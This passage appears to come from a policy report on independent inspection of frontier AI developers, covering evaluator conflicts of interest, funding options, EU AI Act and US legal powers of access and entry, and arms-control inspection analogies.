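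People involved in the Forum responded by pointing him to AEF-1. He read it and wrote a second critique. Bak-Coleman (2026), in *Manufacturing Independence in AI Evaluation Pt. 2*, found several gaps:

- AEF-1 asks whether evaluation staff currently work for the developer or its direct competitors, but not whether they recently left or are discussing a job there. One evaluator on METR's November assessment of Anthropic was in talks with Anthropic about a job, and the checklist still correctly recorded "No".
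- It bars control by the company under evaluation, but not by a competitor. Anthropic invested in Goodfire in 2025, and Goodfire is now assessing OpenAI. If Anthropic still has a stake, Goodfire would have to disclose it, but AEF-1 would not automatically rule out the work.
- It can't stop a company from using future access to influence a current evaluation.

The gap on employment is real and easy to close. Bak-Coleman notes that the scientific journal *PNAS* asks authors to declare competing interests from the previous 48 months. His source for the job talks is METR's own disclosures, so METR seems to have told readers more than the checklist required. A stricter standard would also have required taking the person in those talks off the assessment. The conflict disclosures and cool-off periods listed among the protocols in OpenAI's *Our first phase of embedded assessments* are a start.

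A complete ban on former employees as inspectors would exclude people who have trained large models, who are among those best able to inspect them. A waiting period, combined with full disclosure, would exclude fewer of these people.

METR has gone further than most to avoid financial conflicts. Its *Featured Research* says it takes no compensation for its risk assessments. According to METR, it has never accepted funding from AI companies and can't take donations made by, or at the direction of, employees of frontier developers. It does use significant amounts of free computing from the companies for evaluations, research and engineering, and although these credits can't cover anyone's personal expenses, a company can withdraw them.

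These rules don't fully answer Bak-Coleman's criticism, since a donor with shares in an AI company may not work for one. But his diagrams of who funds whom show connections, not that anyone changed a finding because of them. It's also unclear whether donors would push for harsher or milder reports. Some have AI investments that a bad report could hurt, but many give because they think AI is extremely dangerous, and they might welcome a bad report.

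Bak-Coleman judges independence by METR's own test, which is whether a reasonable outsider who knew all the details would have materially less trust in the assessment. By that test, Accenture's independence is harder to defend than METR's, because Accenture sells services based on the product it is evaluating, while METR is linked to the companies through donors who have no formal say in its reports.

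### Who should pay?

The computer scientist Suresh Venkatasubramanian said in CNBC's *AIs quiet safety gatekeepers are stepping into the spotlight* (2026) that "the problem, as always, is money". The main options for funding inspectors are payment by the developer, philanthropy, an industry levy and the state.

Direct payment is the easiest to arrange and can grow with the industry. It is also closest to the old system in Gujarat, where nearly nine in ten plants that broke the particulate limit got a clean report. SecureBio asks companies to cover its costs in some engagements and takes no payment in others. It discloses which engagements are paid and refuses any payment that depends on the results. This prevents a company from paying more for a favorable result, but a company that pays a flat fee can still hire a different inspector next time.

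Philanthropic funding removes the company's control over the evaluator's income. METR raised commitments of around $71 million in the six months to August 2026, according to its *Updates*, so donors can support at least one large evaluator. Tech Policy Press' *A plan to fund independent assessments of general purpose AI* warns that such support is unpredictable and too small for the whole field. Donors also choose which risks get attention, and may prefer to fund work on rogue AI over duller questions about whether a company follows its own rules.

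Tech Policy Press proposes that frontier companies pay into a shared fund, starting with the Frontier Model Forum, an industry body. This would work only if the companies gave up control of the fund after paying in. If they ran it, an evaluator might worry about offending all of them. And if payments were voluntary, a company could leave after a bad report.

A compulsory levy would fix both problems, provided an independent body spent the money. American nuclear plants already pay for their resident inspectors this way. The levy would be small for the companies. Even the most rigorous audits on the AAL scale would probably cost several million dollars a year each, while Anthropic alone expects to invest about $200 million a year in AI safety under its partnership with Accenture.

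The state could instead pay from taxes, as Britain does for its AI Security Institute. Evaluators would then depend on politicians, who can cut a budget or decide to go easy on a national champion. CNBC reports that President Trump praised AI executives for their "tremendous self-policing", and a government with that view might not fund tough inspectors. Mixed funding spreads these risks. METR already receives some money from the British institute and from a contract with the European AI Office.

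A compulsory levy comes closest to the system that worked in Gujarat, especially if the body that collects it also assigns the evaluators and re-checks their work. A levy requires a law, and until one is passed, the best substitute is evaluators who are funded by donors and free to publish. Companies that prefer to pay their own evaluators could at least let someone else choose them.

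## Legal rights to enter, inspect and demand records

METR, Apollo Research and Accenture work inside AI developers by invitation, so a developer with something to hide could decline to invite them. A law can make access compulsory. But laws loosely described as granting inspection powers often let a government do only one of four things: demand documents, test a model, require an outside audit, or enter the premises.

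### What each power can reveal

Suppose a company has secretly trained a dangerous model. If a regulator orders it to list its training runs, the company searches its own files and can leave that run out. A regulator with the power to test models can test this one only if she knows it exists. A law requiring a yearly audit gives an outsider access to the records, but the company may be allowed to choose the auditor. Officials with a right of entry can go to the office, question whoever is there and copy files before anyone has decided what to show them, though they may search the wrong office.

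A written demand for information may not uncover what a company is hiding. In 2016 the US Federal Trade Commission (FTC) was investigating Uber's data security and had ordered the company to describe any breaches. Ten days after Uber's security chief, Joseph Sullivan, testified to the FTC under oath, he learned that hackers had stolen data on tens of millions of customers and drivers. Uber paid the hackers $100,000 and had them sign a promise to keep quiet. The FTC found out a year later, when Uber's new management disclosed the theft. In 2022 a jury convicted Sullivan of obstruction for the concealment.

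### Europe's powers over AI models

The EU's AI Act gives officials different powers over models and systems. A model is the trained network, and a system is a product built on one, such as a chatbot. The AI Office, part of the European Commission, enforces the rules for general-purpose models, which can do many different tasks.

The European Commission can start by asking a developer for documents. Springlex's *Article 91 Power to request documentation and information* (2024) reproduces the article that allows this, which covers the technical documentation the developer must keep and any other information the Commission needs to check compliance. If that isn't enough, the AI Office can test the model. The European Commission's *Article 92* also lets the office run tests to investigate serious risks to the EU as a whole, for example after a warning from its panel of scientific experts.

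The European Commission's *Commission Implementing Regulation (EU) 2026/1755* (2026) lets the Commission demand access for these tests to the weights, the source code and the machines that host the model, as well as every level of access that the developer's own employees have. On paper, this goes well beyond what OpenAI agreed with its four assessors in November. The Commission can also order the developer to switch off any logging that would show what the evaluators are doing. That should keep the evaluators' questions secret, although they can't easily check that the developer has obeyed.

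The Commission chooses the outside experts who run tests for it. It must consider their ties to every developer, including contracts from at least the previous 12 months. The developer can object to an expert, but the Commission decides.

A developer that refuses access, ignores a request or gives misleading answers risks a fine of up to 3 per cent of its worldwide annual turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, according to the European Commission's *Article 101*. The AI Office can also ask a developer to restrict, withdraw or recall a model. All these powers have applied since 2 August 2026. However, the European Commission's *The Commissions’ enforcement powers related to AI Act obligations* describes technical talks with developers as the "first tool of choice".

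A developer with a turnover of €50 billion faces a maximum fine of €1.5 billion. If a violation is worth €500 million to the developer, the AI Office needs at least a 25 per cent chance of catching it to deter it, by the formula used earlier (0.5 / (0.5 + 1.5)). If the violation is worth €5 billion, the AI Office needs a 77 per cent chance, which no regulator could promise. Losing the European market might cost the developer more than the fine, so the threat of a recall may be the stronger deterrent.

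The AI Office sent its first formal requests for information in late August. Mondaq's *The European Commission's First Use Of EU AI Act Investigatory Powers* describes two sets. One went to developers and covered safety, security and independent outside evaluations, among other topics. The other went to more than 30 companies that hadn't published summaries of their training data. The Commission hasn't named the recipients, though Euractiv's *L'UE demande aux développeurs d'IA de détailler leurs pratiques de sécurité* reports that they included the leading developers.

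Lawyers differ on how to describe these requests. Mondaq calls them legally binding, while Mätzler, in *Takeaways for GPAI providers from the AI Office's first requests for information*, notes that they were titled "Simple request for information". Under the rules for AI systems, a company may ignore a simple request and risks a fine only if it gives a false or misleading answer. But for models, Article 101 allows a fine for failing to comply with any request under Article 91. If the AI Office relied on Article 91, as one would expect for model developers, the companies had to answer.

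etailment's *EU-Kommission* (2026) reports that the European Commission is building its own secure environments for testing the most advanced models. The Commission doesn't want to rely only on what developers tell it.

Most of the relevant developers have also signed the EU's Code of Practice. Signatories agree to have qualified outsiders evaluate their riskiest models, unless a model is similar to one already shown to be safe or they can't find a suitable evaluator. They must give evaluators adequate access, information and time, and they promise not to retaliate against those who follow the code's conditions. But the developer picks the evaluator, and the European Parliament and Council's *Regulation (EU) 2026/1744* (2026) describes such codes as having "limited legal effect". However, the Commission must consider a developer's commitments under the code when it sets a fine.

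### Entering premises in Europe

Articles 91 to 93 give officials no right to enter a building. The 2026 regulation created that right, but only for AI systems. Since 2 August the AI Office has been able to inspect companies that build a system on their own general-purpose model, as OpenAI does with ChatGPT. Its officials may enter the company's premises in the EU, copy records, question staff and seal rooms or files during the inspection. If the company obstructs the officials, national authorities must help them, with the police if necessary.

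The AI Office can also order a company to preserve data, which is useful because staff can delete a log in seconds. It can fine a company up to 5 per cent of its average daily turnover for each day that the company refuses an inspection. Its officials must notify the national authority before they arrive, but the EU's product safety law, on which this power builds, allows them to inspect the company without giving it notice.

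While governments were negotiating the regulation, Agence Europe's *Second compromise on revision of AI Act frames and limits powers* compared these powers to those in competition law. The Commission has used its competition powers for decades to carry out unannounced inspections, known as dawn raids, which give some idea of how an AI inspection might go. During a raid on the fragrance company IFF in 2023, a senior employee deleted WhatsApp messages he had exchanged with a competitor. The Commission noticed, recovered the messages with the company's help and fined IFF €15.9 million, whereas a written request would have given the employee weeks to delete them.

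The right of entry applies only within the EU, and the leading American developers do most of their research and training elsewhere. Officials who entered a Dublin office might find mainly sales staff and lawyers, but they could still ask for files that those people can open from the office. In a 2024 foreign subsidies case, the Commission raided the Polish and Dutch offices of the Chinese scanner maker Nuctech and demanded emails stored in China. An EU judge refused to suspend the demand. Nobody has tested whether the same reasoning would cover a training log in California.

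The inspection must also concern the rules for AI systems, many of which don't apply yet. The duties for high-risk systems start in December 2027 at the earliest. A model that staff use only in California isn't in service in the EU, so these rules don't cover that internal deployment.

If officials inspecting a chatbot found evidence that its maker had broken the rules for models, they might be able to use that evidence, because the law lets them use what they collect for the purposes of the whole AI Act. However, they have to tell the company what the inspection is about, and they can't freely search for other violations. In 2015 the EU's highest court annulled two inspection decisions against the German railway company Deutsche Bahn because the Commission had briefed its officials about a separate suspicion before an earlier raid.

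### American laws, bills and promises

In the United States, states have passed the laws, while Congress has only bills and the White House relies on voluntary agreements.

| Measure | Status | What it does |
|---|---|---|
| California SB 53 | Law since January 2026 | Requires safety plans and incident reports, with penalties of up to $1 million per violation |
| New York RAISE Act | Law, in effect from January 2027 | Requires safety plans and incident reports within 72 hours, with penalties of up to $1 million, or $3 million for repeat violations |
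| Illinois SB 315 | Law, with audits from January 2028 | Requires a yearly independent audit |
| California SB 813 | Proposed in 2025 | State-approved private bodies would certify developers that volunteer |
| California AB 1405 | Proposed in 2025 | AI auditors would enrol with the state |
| Secure AI Act | Federal bill, July 2026 | The National Security Agency (NSA) would get models before release |
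| Data Center Act | Federal bill, July 2026 | Large data centres would publish their power and water use |
| FRONTIER Act | Federal bill | Would put California's frontier safety rules under federal control |
| Agreements with the Center for AI Standards and Innovation | Promise | Developers let the centre test models before release |
| White House accord | Promise, September 2026 | Six companies accept outside assessment |

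The American measures rely on reports, tests and audits, and none is built around a right for officials to enter an AI company.

Illinois has gone furthest on audits. SB 315 applies to frontier developers with more than $500 million in annual revenue, which must publish a summary of each audit, according to MINT Research's *Frontier AI Oversight and Governance*. Each developer hires its own auditor, much as companies did under the old system in Gujarat, so it can look for a lenient one.

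California's SB 813, as its sponsor proposed it in 2025, would have let the state approve private verification bodies and given developers certified by those bodies some protection in court. The state's AB 1405 would have given the public a place to report misconduct by auditors. Either bill could make audits more trustworthy, but neither would have required developers to undergo them.

The strongest federal proposal is Senator Mark Warner's Secure AI Act. King & Spalding's *From Voluntary Engagement to Mandatory Access* (2026) explains that the bill would make developers of the most dangerous models give the NSA the weights and the software needed to run them at least 21 days before release. That is about 15 working days, fewer than the 20 that are appropriate for most evaluations under the EU's code. The NSA couldn't block the release or order changes, and the bill doesn't cover what happens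 if the tests aren't finished in time.

A developer that withheld a model would face a fine of at least $100,000 for each day the model was on sale. For a company earning $10 million a day from the model, the minimum fine would be 1 per cent of those earnings. Courts could impose more, but a developer in a hurry might treat the minimum as a cost of doing business.

Warner's Data Center Act would instead help inspectors by requiring every site with a power demand of 25 megawatts or more to disclose its electricity and water use and its backup power. The government would publish these figures each year, and the bill would cancel any confidentiality clause that prevented their disclosure. At 1.4 kilowatts per chip, 25 megawatts is enough for about 18,000 chips, so the bill would not cover smaller clusters. Operators would write their own reports, but they could face penalties of up to $100,000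 a day for a false figure, which would also have to match the utility's records to go unnoticed. King & Spalding thinks Congress is unlikely to pass either bill in its current form before the session ends.

For now, the federal government tests AI models by agreement with developers. Claims Journal's *Google, Microsoft to Give US Agency Early Access to AI Models* (2026) reports that Google, Microsoft and xAI joined OpenAI and Anthropic in May 2026 in letting the Center for AI Standards and Innovation examine their models before release. The centre had by then completed more than 40 evaluations, including some of unreleased models. This access is useful, but a developer can withdraw it, and no statute had established the centre at that point. An executive order in June also invited developers to submit models for cybersecurity testing up to 30 days before release.

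### What investigators can compel

General consumer protection and business laws already give American investigators some power over AI companies. The FTC can issue a civil investigative demand, which works much like a subpoena and can require documents, written answers and testimony under oath. The FTC can also order companies to file special reports about their business, even if it doesn't suspect them of breaking the law. If a company refuses a demand, the FTC has to ask a court to enforce it, and the company can argue that the demand is too broad.

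California's attorney general can likewise subpoena witnesses and records before filing a case. After filing one, as he has against OpenAI, he can also demand to enter the defendant's property to inspect, photograph or test things there, a right each side has in a California lawsuit. The defendant can object, and a judge may limit the visit, so the defendant would have plenty of warning. The visit could still help if the attorney general wanted an expert to examine a monitoring system in operation.

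Both investigators usually act on a particular suspicion, except when the FTC orders special reports, and neither routinely visits companies that appear to comply. Once an investigation begins, however, hiding evidence puts individuals at risk as well as the company. Under federal law, an employee who destroys records to obstruct an investigation can face up to 20 years in prison, which may influence an engineer more than a fine that the shareholders would pay.

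### Inspection rights between states

Countries have agreed to much stronger rights of entry in arms control. A challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention is hard to prevent because the convention's Executive Council has only 12 hours to block it and needs a three-quarters vote to do so.

The host gets at least 12 hours' notice before the inspectors land, and can then take up to 108 hours to let them into the site while the two sides negotiate managed access. That makes five days in total, although the inspectors can monitor vehicles leaving the site for much of this time. It would be hard to dismantle a chemical weapons plant in five days, but an AI company could pause a forbidden training run before the inspectors set out.

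No government has ever requested a challenge inspection under the Chemical Weapons Convention, probably because a request is a public accusation. It may reveal what the accuser's intelligence agencies know, and it invites a counter-accusation. If the inspectors find nothing, the accuser is embarrassed and the host appears innocent even if it is guilty. Routine inspections carry no accusation, and the convention's inspectors have made thousands of them at chemical plants.

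The IAEA has a right of entry and uses it. After discovering how much Iraq had hidden, the agency drew up the Additional Protocol, now in force in more than 140 countries. The protocol allows complementary access, which means visits to places that inspectors don't routinely check. The agency normally gives at least 24 hours' notice. If its inspectors are already at a nuclear site for another purpose, they can ask to see any other building there with two hours' notice, or less in exceptional circumstances.

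Complementary access is weaker at places the host hasn't declared. The agency can generally only take environmental samples there, such as swabs, and a host that can't let inspectors in may try to satisfy them in some other way. A swab can pick up traces of uranium even after a careful cleaning. Computation leaves no such residue, so AI inspectors would need access to the chips and records.

Some proposals would give AI inspectors similar rights. The draft treaty on superintelligence would allow challenge inspections of suspicious sites, and the most rigorous audits on the AAL scale include unannounced visits. The IAEA's two-hour rule would also suit a large data centre, where inspectors who had come to count chips in one hall could ask to see the next. They wouldn't have to accuse the host of anything, and could make such requests at random so that the host couldn't tell whether a request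 was routine or prompted by suspicion.

The United States and China announced a dialogue on AI and a channel for reporting incidents in September 2026, but neither requires a country to admit inspectors. Each government can investigate companies in its own country. China's 2023 rules on generative AI, for example, require companies to cooperate with official inspections and explain their training data and algorithms. But the other government would have little reason to trust the results of these domestic investigations.

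### The gap between the laws and the plans

The technical proposals depend on rights that no current AI law provides. Inspectors who count chips want to leave seals and cameras in place between visits, but the AI Office can seal a room only for the duration of an inspection. The right of entry covers the premises of the company under inspection. Developers rent much of their computing, and a cloud provider's data center might not count as the developer's premises.

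The Commission's rules for testing models come closest to embedded evaluation, because they can cover everything an employee can access. But each test needs a formal decision with a stated purpose, and the rules do not provide for inspectors who stay on site for years, as they do at nuclear plants in the United States.

Different European rules let officials order access, enter offices or require companies to preserve records, and an investigator could combine these powers. For example, an investigator might start with a preservation order, inspect a chatbot maker's offices in Dublin, and test the underlying model a month later. The AI Office has not publicly tried anything like this, so companies don't know how far a court would let it go.

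### The case for and against compulsory entry

Voluntary inspection misses the companies that most need it. Suppose a surprise visit catches 60 per cent of the violators it reaches, but only 30 per cent of violators would agree to one. The visits would catch 18 per cent of all violators, compared with 60 per cent if no company could refuse. Outsiders could treat a refusal as a warning sign, but many honest companies also refuse.

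The most serious argument against requiring developers to hand over model weights is that the weights could leak. An inspectorate that held several developers' weights would be an attractive target for spies, and governments don't always keep their own secrets. In 2016 and 2017, a group calling itself the Shadow Brokers published hacking tools that had come from the NSA, the agency to which Warner's bill would send the weights. An inspectorate can reduce this danger by examining models on the developer's premises and taking away only its conclusions.

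Secure enclaves may also help. MINT Research describes a test in August 2026 in which the auditing institute AVERI examined Google's commercial model Gemini 2.5 Flash-Lite inside one. The enclave hid the questions from Google and the model's weights from AVERI. But AVERI couldn't inspect all the code, and it relied partly on Google's own services to verify that the enclave was genuine. The method is better suited to evaluations that both sides want to succeed than to those in which the host may be cheating.

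In the United States, compulsory entry must also comply with the Fourth Amendment, which forbids unreasonable searches. In 1975 a workplace safety inspector tried to enter the non-public area of an electrical and plumbing business in Idaho, and its owner, Bill Barlow, refused because the inspector had no warrant. The Supreme Court agreed with him in 1978, but held that inspectors could get a warrant without evidence of a specific violation, for example by showing that they had picked the business under a neutral plan. They can ask a judge for the warrant without telling the owner, so the visit can still be a surprise.

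The US Supreme Court allows inspections without a warrant in a few closely regulated industries. In 2015 it said it had recognised only four: selling alcohol, dealing in firearms, mining and running a car scrapyard. It refused to add hotels. AI developers have nothing like the long history of regulation that some of these industries have, so a law that let officials enter without a warrant would probably face a challenge. A warrant based on random selection would be less open to challenge and nearly as effective.

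The Constitution also limits what the government can do with secrets it obtains. In 1984 the Supreme Court held that trade secrets can count as property, so the government might owe a developer compensation if it published the developer's training methods. Keeping inspectors' notes confidential reduces that risk, so the risk is a weak reason to bar inspections.

Compulsory visits could make companies less open in other ways. OpenAI invited the Hugging Face investigators back twice when their evidence was incomplete. If the same people had arrived with a warrant and the power to recommend a fine, OpenAI's lawyers might have answered only the questions the law required. Aviation regulators separate the investigators who explain a crash from the officials who punish the airline for this reason. An AI law could likewise create one body to study incidents and another to enforce the rules.

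The visits themselves would require little staff time. If a team of eight spent two weeks at each of five developers four times a year, the visits would take 320 person-weeks annually, or the work of about seven full-time inspectors. Recruiting them would be harder, because anyone who can understand a frontier developer's training code can earn far more as a developer.

The Commission can hire outside experts, but its independence rules count against many of the obvious candidates. METR and Apollo Research know more than almost anyone about examining AI developers, partly because they have agreements with them. Under the 12-month rule, the Commission would have to consider those agreements before appointing either organization.
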